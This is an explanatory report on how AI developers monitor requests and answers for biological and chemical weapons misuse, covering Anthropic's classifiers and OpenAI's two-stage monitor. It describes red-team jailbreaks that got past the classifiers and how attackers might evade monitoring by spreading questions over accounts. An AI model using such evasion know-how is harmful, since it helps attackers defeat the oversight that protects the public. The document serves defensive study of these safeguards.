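# How AI companies monitor the use of their models for weapons misuse, and whether the monitoring stays reliable as models improve

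## What inference monitoring is and what it is meant to catch

Inference monitoring means checking the requests sent to a deployed AI model, and the model's answers, for signs of dangerous use. "Inference" means running a trained model to answer a request. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google serve their most capable models over the internet, so each request and answer passes through systems where the company can add checks. The developer of an open-weight model, one whose parameters are public, cannot monitor it this way because anyone can run a copy on their own machines.

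The checks look for several kinds of misuse, cyberattacks among them. The strictest look for help with biological and chemical weapons.

### One request, from login to review

Providers arrange their checks differently, but most use the same parts. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, describes these parts in general terms.

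The provider already knows something about the account. It may use internet addresses to block users from sanctioned countries, and it may require proof of identity before giving access to certain capabilities. Identity checks were still mostly at the idea stage in mid-2025, when the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), a catalogue of safeguards against biological misuse, listed them as experimental or proposed. Users can disguise their location or present a stolen identity, so neither check is reliable on its own.

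A classifier then checks the question. This is a model that scores a text, or a whole exchange, for whether it belongs to a forbidden category. A developer can build one quickly by instructing an ordinary language model to judge each text, but this uses computing time and slows the service. A dedicated classifier, trained on examples of permitted and forbidden content, takes longer to build but is faster and costs less to run. Either way, someone has to choose a threshold, the score above which the system acts.

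If the question passes, the model starts working on it but may decline to answer because its developer trained it to refuse such requests. An activation probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal numerical states instead of its text, can run at the same time with very little extra computation. Developers generally have to retrain probes for each new version of the model. Another classifier can score the answer as the model writes it and stop it partway. Stopping or rerouting an answer before the user has received all of it is called real-time blocking.

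The provider then stores the exchange, unless the customer's contract rules that out. Offline monitoring, the analysis of stored traffic, can detect what a check on a single exchange misses, such as a user who returns for weeks with related questions, each innocent by itself. People review the doubtful cases. On Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, for example, authorised employees assess flagged content when the confidence of the automated classification is too low. Reviewers handle ambiguous cases better than software does, but they are slow, and users lose some privacy when reviewers read their conversations. Finally, the provider can close the session, ban the account or, in severe cases, go to the police.

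### Refusal training is a different safeguard

Monitoring is separate from the model's own refusals, though people easily confuse them because both leave the user without an answer. Refusal training changes the model by showing it examples of requests it should decline, or rewarding it for answers that human raters prefer, until it usually declines such requests. Monitoring adds separate systems around the model without changing it. The Frontier Model Forum's catalogue of safeguards lists refusals under "behavioral alignment" and monitoring under "detection and intervention". Its other categories are limiting what a model knows (for example, by filtering the training data), controlling who gets access, and supporting outside defences such as the screening of DNA orders. Of the technical safeguards in the catalogue, only refusal training and automated monitoring of inputs and outputs appear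 in every member firm's safety framework.

Separating the classifier from refusal training matters because the two fail in different ways. Refusal training changes how a model responds but leaves its underlying knowledge in place. A jailbreak, an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should prevent, can bring that knowledge out again. So can further training on a few dozen harmful examples, where a provider lets customers adjust a model. An input that gets past the refusal training does not necessarily get past a classifier that runs outside the model. The Forum's case for layers depends on this difference, because several imperfect barriers help if their failures are uncorrelated. That condition can be hard to meet, since some developers use a second copy of the same language model as the classifier, and the two copies may well fail on the same inputs.

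The Frontier Model Forum notes that outright refusal can make misuse less visible, because someone who is refused may try other routes. It allows that monitoring might replace refusals in some settings as well as accompany them. One experimental proposal goes further and would slow down or degrade the answers to a user who seems suspicious, without telling them. If the suspicion is wrong, a legitimate scientist could get bad information without knowing why.

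### Why biology, and whom the checks are for

Biological weapons could cause very great harm, and some of what is needed to make them is easy to get. The Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* points out that recipes for biological agents are widely available and that basic laboratory kits sell for a few hundred dollars. The main barrier for most people has been skill, in particular knowing why an experiment failed and what to change. Language models now do well on written tests of this skill. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 troubleshooting questions from the non-profit SecureBio, three dozen leading experts averaged 22% on the portions they took, while recent models working alone scored 55% to 61%. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all tightened their precautions because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific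 background to develop biological weapons.

AI companies could try to remove weapons-related knowledge from their models, but much of it is dual use. The knowledge of pathogens that could help someone build a weapon also helps people develop vaccines. So the companies have largely left this knowledge in and tried to monitor how people use the models.

AI companies worry about two kinds of user: a novice who wants a weapon that already exists, and a well-resourced team with trained scientists that wants a new one. Anthropic divides its capability thresholds the same way, with CB-1 covering significant help with known chemical or biological weapons and CB-2 covering help with novel ones. The distinction also matters for monitoring, because a novice has to ask a great deal, often in plain words, while an expert team can ask less and its questions presumably look much more like ordinary research.

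### What is known about uplift

How much a missed request matters depends on uplift, which is how much more a person can do with the model than with other tools. For example, a model that repeats what is in a textbook provides little uplift to someone who already has the book.

The uplift is large for biology tasks done on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave biology novices difficult problems from eight test sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices who could use models from mid-2025 were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four test sets that had an expert score. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty in getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards. That figure should worry anyone who relies on the safeguards, but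 it is self-reported, and the participants were answering test questions, many of which a filter tuned to catch weapons work might rightly have let through.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised laboratory trial run in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. Of the 153 participants, all with minimal laboratory experience, 77 were assigned to use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI alongside the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over 39 four-hour sessions, they worked on five tasks that together model the making of a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received no instruction beyond safety training and an introduction to language models. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in. The models' safety classifiers were turned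 off, so the trial measured roughly the help that monitoring is meant to prevent.

Four people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, against five without (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model group had numerically higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks, with the clearest gap in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3%. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated a 1.4-fold increase in success on a typical task, with a 95% range from 0.74 (a loss) to 2.62.

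This is weaker reassurance than the headline suggests. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It also left out the buying of materials and the setting up of a laboratory, which cuts the other way, since a real attacker would face both. Four in ten of the model users never uploaded a picture for the model to look at. Hong and colleagues themselves warn against using the result as an estimate of the worst case. (The Frontier Model Forum helped to fund the trial and had a seat on its advisory board, but no authority over the design.)

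The result still surprised most experts and forecasters, and several lowered their estimates of present risk, according to one of the trial's organisers in a post for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. The organiser argues that companies should build safeguards before a trial proves they are needed, because classifiers take months to develop, and also notes that the trial tested only novices. Trials of expert teams working on new designs are harder to run, and researchers have not yet worked out how to do them.

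The dispute since then has been over why the novices failed. If they lacked tacit knowledge, the know-how that comes only from practice, better models may not change much. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reexamined the participants' notebooks and chat transcripts in November 2026 and found a good deal of bad advice. In one task, the original analysis had counted 56 model users as having requested the right materials. By their last attempt, only 29 were using the right materials and the right method, and 12 of those 29 succeeded. The reanalysis also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes. Jia, Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, add that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only foundational laboratory skills, so inexperience is a poor safeguard. Both papers come from SecureBio, which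 works on this risk, and neither replaces a new trial. No one has published a comparable trial with later models.

Results for other weapons are also mixed. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), an Amazon-led study, compared attack plans that people with a little relevant schooling drafted with and without a model. Experts graded the plans. Some model-assisted plans contained expert-quality instructions, but the study confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons.

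The present size of the uplift is uncertain, but it is probably growing. Forecasters surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* thought that if a repeat of the laboratory trial showed fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely. This is opinion rather than measurement, but it suggests why a monitor that performs as well next year as it does now may still leave more risk, because each request it misses could help the sender more.

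### The arithmetic of rare events

Almost nobody who asks a chatbot about biology wants a weapon, so even an accurate monitor can flag far more harmless exchanges than dangerous ones. In a hypothetical case, a provider handles 100 million exchanges, of which 100 are dangerous. Its monitor has a recall of 95%, meaning it flags 95% of the dangerous exchanges, and a false positive rate of 0.1%, meaning it wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. The monitor would then flag 95 dangerous exchanges and about 100,000 harmless ones, so only about one flag in a thousand would be correct.

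In general, if *p* is the share of exchanges that are dangerous, *r* the recall and *f* the false positive rate, the share of flags that are real is

*rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

When *p* is one in a million, the share of flags that are real depends mostly on the false positive rate, *f*. Perfect recall would add five true flags and barely change that share. For even half of the flags to be real, *f* would have to fall to about one in a million.

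A cascade gets part of the way there. In a cascade a cheap monitor screens all traffic and passes suspicious cases to a costlier, more accurate one. Suppose that the second monitor keeps 95% of the dangerous cases it receives and clears 99% of the harmless ones:

| Set-up (invented numbers) | Dangerous exchanges flagged | Harmless exchanges flagged | Real flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor, 0.1% false positives | 95 | about 100,000 | 1 in 1,050 |
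| One monitor, 0.01% false positives | 95 | about 10,000 | 1 in 106 |
| Cascade of two monitors | 90 | about 1,000 | 1 in 12 |

At five minutes a case, human reviewers would need more than 8,000 hours for the first row and about 90 for the last, but the monitoring in the last row would miss five more dangerous exchanges.

False flags also concentrate in certain subjects. At a rate of 0.1%, the 100 million exchanges produce 100,000 false flags. If one million of the exchanges concern biology and nearly all the false flags fall among them, the monitor wrongly flags about one biology exchange in ten. If the provider blocks every flagged exchange, biologists will stop using its models fairly quickly.

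Recall, the share of dangerous exchanges that a monitor flags, can also mislead. Someone working towards a weapon would ask many questions, and if a monitor catches 30% of dangerous exchanges and its misses are independent, it has a 97% chance of flagging at least one of ten dangerous exchanges. But the misses often won't be independent, since a jailbreak that works once may well work again. Developers also have to estimate recall on test cases, many of which they or their contractors wrote, because nobody knows how many dangerous exchanges real traffic contains.

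### Detection, coverage and response

"Reliable" monitoring can therefore refer to detection, coverage or response. Detection is whether the monitor recognises a dangerous exchange when it runs on one, and it is measured by recall and the false positive rate. Coverage is whether the monitor runs on the traffic. Even an excellent classifier will miss misuse by customers or in products that the provider has exempted. Response is whether a flag leads to effective action, such as a blocked answer or a banned account, soon enough to matter.

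Weak coverage, detection or response limits the whole system, however strong the other two are. If a monitor covers 90% of traffic, flags 95% of the dangerous exchanges there, and 80% of those flags lead to effective action, the system stops about 68% of dangerous exchanges. The true share would be lower, because this calculation assumes that dangerous users are spread evenly over the traffic, and a determined one will look for the 10% that isn't monitored.

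Better models could affect detection, coverage and response separately. The Frontier Model Forum expects detection to become harder as models become more capable, though the same progress gives developers stronger models to build classifiers from. Coverage depends more on contracts and product decisions than on how good the classifier is. Response depends on how many flags reviewers receive and how many of those are worth reading.

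## Anthropic's classifiers on requests and answers

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, screens requests and answers on its more capable models for help with biological and chemical weapons, and it can stop an answer while the model is still writing it. It calls the monitors Constitutional Classifiers because it trains them using a written set of rules, the "constitution". Most of the figures on how well they work come from Anthropic, although outsiders did much of the testing by trying to get past them.

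### From written rules to a trained classifier

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, January 2025) described the method. Developers start with two lists in ordinary language, one of content to block and one of content to allow. In the chemical-weapons version, the blocked content includes acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, and the allowed content includes high-school chemistry and the properties of household products. The list of allowed content keeps the classifier from flagging all chemistry.

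Anthropic then uses a "helpful-only" model, one without refusal training, to write training questions in every category on both lists and to answer them. Software creates more examples by translating these, rewording them and combining them with known jailbreaks, and another model generates new attacks. The developers add a large amount of harmless text from contractors. If a new threat appears, they can change the rules and generate new examples without waiting for real cases. However, the classifier learns from weapons questions written by a language model, and real attackers may ask different ones.

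The 2025 system had separate classifiers for input and output. The input classifier read the whole request. The output classifier's task was harder because users saw each answer as the model produced it, and the system could not take back text it had already shown. So after every token (a word or part of a word), the classifier estimated how likely the complete answer was to be harmful. If the estimate passed a threshold, the system stopped the answer.

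To train this, Sharma and colleagues minimised

*λL* + Σ BCE(*y*, *p*ₜ),

where the sum runs over all the tokens of an example. Here *y* is 1 for a harmful example and 0 for a harmless one, and *p*ₜ is the score after token *t*. BCE, binary cross-entropy, is a penalty that grows as the score moves away from the right label: −log *p*ₜ for a harmful example and −log(1 − *p*ₜ) for a harmless one. *L* is the usual penalty for predicting the next token badly, which steadies the training, and *λ* sets its weight. As training went on, they gradually replaced each score with the highest score so far. This matches how the classifier works in service, where a single score above the threshold ends the answer whatever would have come later.

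### The first tests

Sharma and colleagues mainly wanted to stop universal jailbreaks, which work across many questions. Through HackerOne, a company that runs reward programmes for finding security flaws, they invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 actively took part. The attackers tried to get the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They could earn up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many of the ten questions they got the model to answer. A grading model compared each answer with those of a model without safeguards, and an answer passed if it had at least half as much of the relevant detail.

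Sharma and colleagues estimate that the participants spent 4,720 hours on this, with a 90% range from 3,242 to 7,417. None of the participants' 113 reports passed on all ten questions, and nine passed on more than six. When the standard was the full detail of an unguarded model's answers, no report passed on more than five.

But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, too much for a commercial product. The test also exposed a fault outside the classifiers. One apparent universal jailbreak worked only because the system could send up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged the answer.

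The researchers then built a system against chemical weapons that was more permissive and needed less computing. It blocked more than 95% of a set of machine-generated attacks, while the model alone refused 14%. It raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the computing needed to answer requests. People had spent thousands of hours attacking the earlier system but not this one, so the paper's best evidence of robustness and its best evidence of usability come from different systems.

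A public challenge with eight questions on chemical weapons followed, and this time some people got through. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) states that 339 people got past the classifiers on the first question, and four of them went on to answer all eight. Each of the four needed an estimated 33 hours or more, with an average of 50. Their answers usually had less detail than an unguarded model's, but participants moved on as soon as an answer passed and had little reason to improve it.

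### Judging the question and answer together

Further testing found attacks that evaded both classifiers. One weakness was that the output classifier checked only the answer, which can look harmless without the question. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the pair with a single "exchange classifier", which scores the answer together with the request as the model generates the answer.

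Attacks that got past the older classifiers often made the model perform worse. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, one attack cut Claude Opus 4's score from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another cut it to 49%. The gap between the two results worried Cunningham and colleagues because it suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce the model's performance even less.

The exchange classifier was about 50% more expensive to run than the pair it replaced. Cunningham and colleagues therefore had a smaller classifier screen traffic first and pass about 10% of it to the exchange classifier. This cascade, with newer models and better engineering, cost less than a fifth as much as the exchange classifier alone.

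Anthropic then replaced the smaller classifier with an activation probe. For each token, the probe multiplies each of the monitored model's internal values by a learned weight and adds up the results. In an example based on Google's Gemma models, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion.

Training such a probe raises a difficulty, because the label belongs to the whole exchange and most harmful exchanges begin harmlessly. If the training penalised every token equally, the probe would learn to be suspicious of innocent openings. Cunningham and colleagues first averaged the scores over 16 successive tokens, so that one odd word could not set off an alarm. They then weighted the penalty at each token by

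*w*ₜ = exp(*z*ₜ/*τ*) / Σ exp(*z*ₛ/*τ*),

where *z*ₜ is the averaged score, the sum runs over all positions *s* in the exchange, and *τ* is a constant that controls how sharply the weight concentrates on high scores. A low score at the start of a harmful exchange then counts for little. A confident alarm in a harmless exchange counts for a great deal, as it should, since one alarm is enough to cut an answer off.

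The probe and the separate classifier also made errors that were less correlated than those of two separate classifiers, so they work well as layers. But on its own, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests. In the final system, the probe screens all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to the classifier. The score that decides those exchanges is weighted 55% to the probe and 45% to the classifier.

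In December 2025, Anthropic ran this system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in "shadow" mode, alongside the live service but without affecting users. Red teamers also spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking it to find weaknesses. In the comparison below, an attack counts as a high-risk vulnerability if, for more than five of eight questions, it got answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

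| System | Computing cost (older system = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The cost saving is large and credible. The gain in robustness is less certain because the attackers found so few vulnerabilities. If the final system were no better than the cascade, 198,000 attempts would turn up 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, so finding one is weak evidence of an improvement. Even if it were no better than the oldest system in the table, the chance of finding one or none would be about 12%. The questions, rewards and guarded models also changed between some of the tests, which makes the results harder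 to compare.

No red teamer in the rewards programme found a universal jailbreak for the final system. None found one for the cascade either, but experts outside the programme did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools. Failure to find a universal jailbreak in a rewards programme is therefore limited evidence that a skilled team could not find one.

The refusal rate of 0.05% is well below the extra 0.38% in the first paper, though slightly higher than the rates for the two intermediate systems. It can still burden biologists. If one exchange in a hundred is about biology and nearly all refusals occur in those exchanges, the system refuses about one biology exchange in twenty.

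### What the monitoring costs

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the bioweapon classifiers make up close to 5% of total inference costs for some models. That looks high beside the 40-fold saving that Cunningham and colleagues report. If the older system in their table added about a quarter to the cost of answering, as the one in the first paper did, the new one would add less than 1%. But Amodei did not say which models or classifier versions he meant, and the new system was still running in shadow mode the previous December. A classifier also makes up a larger share of the total cost when the model it guards is cheap to run.

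Amodei worries that competition will lead companies to drop their classifiers. Nothing requires companies to keep them, and any company could cut its costs below its rivals' by dropping them. He wants transparency rules first and thinks it may soon be time for laws aimed specifically at biological weapons. Cheaper monitoring reduces the incentive to drop the classifiers but doesn't remove it, because they also take staff time and annoy some customers.

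Holden Karnofsky, who advises Anthropic on its safety policy, describes the staff work involved in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Engineers have to build the classifiers into the service and keep both up to date. Other staff handle complaints about harmless work being blocked, decide who gets an exemption, and make sure that partners who serve Claude on their own platforms run the same classifiers. Karnofsky thinks Anthropic would not have reached its present robustness without a formal policy requiring it. He is unsure whether the result was worth the effort, and he asks whether moderate protection on more topics might have been better than strong protection on a few.

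### The safeguard plan of May 2025

Anthropic began using the classifiers in May 2025 to guard Claude Opus 4, as part of what it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Its policy required safeguards that were robust to persistent attempts at misuse. Anthropic interpreted this as requiring significant obstacles in the most likely paths to harm, and acknowledged that a stricter interpretation was possible.

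The plan had six parts. Nine months later, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) described how they had changed.

| Safeguard | Plan in May 2025 | Position in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time classifiers | Stop weapons-related answers as the model writes them | Still in use, after repeated changes to make them cheaper and more robust |
| Offline monitoring | Run stronger classifiers on stored traffic to find jailbreaks in use | "De-emphasized" |
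| Access controls | Vet users by hand and lift the blocking where their work requires it | Up to 10,000 exemptions at one life-sciences company, US government users with security clearance, and a few hundred others |
| Bug bounty | Pay $1,500 to $26,000 for universal jailbreaks | Up to $45,000, with more than 100 people active in an average month |
| Threat intelligence | Pay contractors to watch forums and black markets for jailbreaks and stolen access keys | No universal jailbreaks found |
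| Rapid response | Adjust the classifiers, often within 1 to 10 days, or redesign them over weeks or months | Slower than Anthropic had hoped |

Before the launch, Anthropic combined 25 harmful biology questions with known jailbreaks to make 10,000 test cases, and the classifiers blocked 99.7% of them. The classifiers also blocked everything from an internal trial in which people planned an attack. They blocked 72.3% of the Virology Capabilities Test, the set of laboratory troubleshooting questions. Anthropic had not expected them to block every question, because the test leaves out clearly hazardous material. The 72.3% therefore gives some idea of how much ordinary virology the classifiers would stop.

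Anthropic tested rapid response in the laboratory by having a language model write variations on attacks from the first half of its red-teaming data, then retraining the classifier on them. The success rate of the attacks in the second half fell from 11% to 0.53%. Retraining took 30 to 40 minutes and checking took an hour or two, but false alarms on a set of advanced biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. In practice, Anthropic took longer than it had hoped to fix the jailbreaks that testers reported, and in February 2026 it was still fixing the most recent one.

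The change to offline monitoring is harder to reconcile with the rest of the plan. Anthropic expects a dangerous user to return with questions for weeks or months, which is the pattern that offline monitoring is best suited to detect. Anthropic explained only that it had not found the measure "actionable enough to prioritize". It withheld parts of the report for safety reasons and may have other ways to detect this pattern.

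### Which models carried the classifiers

In February 2026 the classifiers covered Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5. They did not cover Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4, Opus 3, Haiku 3.5 or the older, weaker models. For those, Anthropic relied on its lower ASL-2 protections: a policy against misuse, refusal training, checks on customers who train a model further, and channels for reporting problems.

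Most of the unguarded models were old, but Haiku 4.5 was one of Anthropic's main commercial products. Anthropic argues that these models could give little help even to an attacker with full access. Its best evidence is a trial in which people spent two days planning how to obtain a biological weapon. Those with an unrestricted Sonnet 4 scored 1.7 times as high as those with only the internet, compared with 2.53 times for Opus 4. Both were below Anthropic's threshold for concern of 2.8, but Opus 4 got the stronger protection as a precaution.

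Other results suggest a smaller gap between the guarded and unguarded models. On one long virology task, Haiku 4.5 scored 0.76 against a threshold of 0.8. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the best score Anthropic lists for an unguarded model is 39.7%, well above the human experts' average. An attacker can choose the weakest model that is still good enough, so the safety of this arrangement depends on tests that stand in for the real task.

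The classifiers were meant for known weapons. The CB-2 threshold covers novel ones, and Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 was not yet capable enough to reach it. For novel weapons, Anthropic listed continued capability testing as its only current safeguard and classifiers as a possible later one.

### Should universal jailbreaks be the main target?

Anthropic concentrates on universal jailbreaks because it assumes that a non-expert would need dozens of answers during the weeks or months it takes to make a biological weapon. A jailbreak that works for only one question would not help such a person much. Neither would one that makes the answers unreliable, because a non-expert usually couldn't tell a correct answer from a plausible wrong one. The most dangerous case is a universal jailbreak that someone posts online, because everyone else can then use it without skill or effort.

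The best attacker in the first paper got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. If a project needs ten such answers and the attacker has an independent 60% chance of getting each one, the chance of getting all ten is about 0.6%. Sharma and colleagues offer a similar model as an illustration, though it is doubtful that the chances are independent.

Anthropic also tested how much a jailbreak helps novices. Twenty-four people with scientific backgrounds but no experience in biology had up to 16 hours to write a plan for acquiring a virus. Eight had only the internet, eight had a model without safeguards, and eight had the guarded model plus a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak for them. The jailbreak group did no better than the internet group, while the group with the unguarded model did significantly better than both. With groups this small, the trial could easily have missed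 a moderate benefit. Anthropic also cautions that other jailbreaks may degrade the model's answers less.

In 2025 Anthropic predicted that effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on at most 10–20% of days. As of February 2026, it knew of none since the launch. Its contractors had also found none in private forums, though Anthropic said they might not have reached the right forums.

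Critics object that these safeguards stop a careless novice but barely slow a determined group. Such a group needs answers only at the few points where it is stuck, and it can keep trying on each one without finding a method that works on every question. It also has time to do this, since the 50 hours that the winners of the public challenge needed on average are about 5% of six months' full-time work by one person. If the group includes a trained biologist, it can also check the answers.

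Defenders of the approach reply that red teamers have help that a real attacker would lack. In the public challenge, a grader told participants when an answer was good enough, and those who solved the sixth question needed at least 40 rounds of feedback. Even after getting seven answers, participants needed three hours or more to get the eighth. This is a good reply when the attacker is a novice, but a much weaker one when the attacker can judge an answer without help.

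They also point out that searching for a jailbreak is conspicuous. Red teamers made 198,000 attempts on the final system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* and found one serious weakness. An attacker who made even a small fraction of that many attempts would leave a long record of blocked weapons questions, and Anthropic could ban the account well before the attacker found a jailbreak. But someone has to review that record and connect the accounts behind it. That is a job for offline monitoring, which Anthropic had by then made a lower priority.

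In 2025, Anthropic thought it unlikely that an attacker would privately find an effective universal jailbreak well before other people did. In 2026 it called this "plausible", but noted that extensive testing had produced only a limited number of universal jailbreaks and that fixing those might also block others that exploit the same weakness. In both years it acknowledged that someone might get a detailed plan in a single session and carry it out without further help. The classifiers also try to block such short requests, but Anthropic says it is less confident of reducing the risk if a short session is all an attacker needs.

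## OpenAI's two-stage biology monitor and account enforcement

OpenAI also assumes that someone building a biological weapon would need to question a model for weeks or months. It tries to block each dangerous answer, and it reviews and bans accounts that keep asking for them. By early 2026, Anthropic had given lower priority to searching stored traffic for such repeated requests, but OpenAI's case for its safeguards depends on looking for them.

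OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the safety report for a product that could browse the web and run code, describes the system as it stood in July 2025. OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as "High" capability in biology and chemistry, which in its safety policy means that a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this, but its earlier models had come close to the threshold, and it thought several small improvements could together take a model across. The agent's main advantage was in research. On ten hard biology questions from SecureBio that needed a thorough literature search, it answered four correctly, while OpenAI's earlier model o3 averaged 1.5.

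### A topic check, then a judgement

The monitor applies a written policy that sorts biological content by risk. "Biological weaponization" covers help that has almost no legitimate use. "High risk dual use" covers practical help with designing, modifying, growing or deploying a self-replicating biological agent, even if the purpose is to develop a vaccine. "Low risk dual use" covers general explanations that would not directly enable anyone to do an experiment. OpenAI trained the AI agent to refuse all weaponization requests and never to give detailed, usable help on dual-use topics, and the monitor checks whether that training worked.

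In the first stage, a fast classifier checks only whether the content is about biology. If it is, the second stage sends it to a reasoning model, a language model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. This model determines which part of the policy a response falls under and whether the user may see it. OpenAI ran both stages on all of the agent's traffic, checking the user's messages, the agent's calls to outside tools and the final answer.

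OpenAI's first stage checks only whether a text is about biology, which is easier than scoring how dangerous an exchange looks, as Anthropic's first stage does. An attacker may also find it harder to hide a text's subject than its purpose. But the slower second-stage model then has to read nearly every biologist's conversation. Blocking could also come slightly late. OpenAI acknowledged that users might briefly see forbidden material in a summary of the agent's reasoning or in the record of its steps, even when the monitor blocked the final answer, but it thought this material would rarely be detailed enough to cause harm.

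### What the published figures imply

OpenAI tested the two stages separately, on very different material.

| Stage | Test set | Recall | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | Prompts and answers meant to resemble real traffic, with synthetic labels | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning monitor | Hard cases that biology experts labelled, including jailbreaks an earlier version had missed and borderline dual-use questions | 83.8% | 64.7% |

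The system blocks a dangerous exchange only if both stages flag it. If their errors are independent, overall recall is 0.960 × 0.838, or about 80%, so roughly one dangerous exchange in five gets past. The result changes little without independence, because recall would be 79.8% if the two stages never missed the same exchange and 83.8% if the reasoning monitor missed everything the topic classifier missed.

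The test sets are a much larger source of uncertainty. OpenAI tested the reasoning monitor on hard cases, so the monitor's recall on plainly worded requests is probably higher than 83.8%, but a determined attacker would send hard cases. The topic classifier's 96% recall comes from material that resembles ordinary traffic, in which few people have reason to disguise a biology question, so its recall on disguised questions could be lower.

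The first stage's figures also give an estimate of how much traffic reaches the second. If *b* is the share of exchanges about biology, *r* the classifier's recall and *q* the share of its flags that are correct, the share it passes on is

*br*/*q* = *b* × 0.960/0.737 ≈ 1.3*b*.

If one million of 100 million exchanges concern biology, as assumed earlier, the classifier would send 960,000 of them to the reasoning model, plus about 340,000 that have nothing to do with biology. The reasoning model would read 1.3% of all traffic. This estimate holds only if the test set contained about as much biology as real traffic does, and OpenAI did not say how much the test set contained.

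The same calculation doesn't work for the second stage, because dangerous exchanges were far more common in its test set than they are in real traffic. If 100 of the 100 million exchanges are dangerous, the two stages together would catch about 80. If the reasoning monitor wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless exchanges it read (an invented figure), it would add 13,000 false flags, so only about one flag in 160 would be correct. OpenAI said it had favoured recall and that the system would sometimes block safe uses.

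The model's training prevents many dangerous answers without the monitor. On difficult prompts from red teamers with doctorates relevant to biosafety, the agent alone responded safely 87.9% of the time. If the monitor then missed a fifth of the rest, about 2.4% of the difficult prompts would still produce an unsafe answer. The rate would be higher if the wording that gets past the model's training also gets past the monitor.

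### What happens after a flag

OpenAI withholds answers that the monitor flags. It also scans conversations for signs that someone is trying to create a biological threat, using automated systems and human reviewers with expertise in the field. It bans such users and tries to recognise them if they return under another account. In "extreme cases" it may notify the police, but the system card does not define an extreme case.

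OpenAI tested this process by sending it two days of traffic from its red teamers. Every red teamer active then ended up in the queue for high-risk human review, and staff banned their accounts. The test shows that the parts of the process work together. But red teamers spend their time trying to get forbidden answers, so they are unusually easy to spot. Someone who asked one dangerous question a week among ordinary laboratory questions would be a harder test.

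*Risky Business*, an analysis by NTI, a non-profit concerned with nuclear and biological threats, accepts that detection is feasible because misuse requires repeated questions. If a monitor catches 80% of dangerous questions and its misses are independent, the chance of asking five without being flagged is about one in 3,100. But a reusable jailbreak would raise that chance, and spreading the questions over several accounts leaves less for reviewers to notice in each.

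OpenAI also considered whether a user could build up dangerous knowledge from individually harmless answers. It thought this unlikely because of a trial in which people without a background in biology took two 60-minute quizzes on producing dangerous agents, one with ChatGPT agent and one with only search engines and other ordinary resources. On one topic, participants averaged 50.5% with the agent and 44.7% without it. On the other, they averaged 36.9% with it and 37.8% without it. OpenAI designed the trial to detect only a large effect, and an hour-long quiz can't show what someone might piece together over several weeks.

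By September 2026, OpenAI had more options short of a ban. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers its most capable widely released model, lists extra monitoring, stricter blocking, an invitation to apply for vetted access, and loss of access to advanced biology or cyber capabilities. OpenAI reserves suspensions and bans for more worrying cases. It may also act on dual-use questions if an account shows malicious intent or keeps seeking practical help that the policy forbids. The list does not include reporting users to the police, but this is not evidence that OpenAI has stopped doing so.

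One of these options is to make the model more cautious. OpenAI trained Astra with a second, stricter refusal boundary that the company can switch on in high-risk situations, so that the model holds back on a wider range of dual-use questions. OpenAI can then act on a suspicion without banning a scientist who may have done nothing wrong.

### When the user belongs to another company

In ChatGPT, OpenAI can act against the account of the person who asks for help with a weapon. But many people use its models through its API, which lets developers build the models into their own products. There, the account belongs to the developer, who may have thousands of users, and OpenAI may be unable to tell whether the developer or one of those users made the request.

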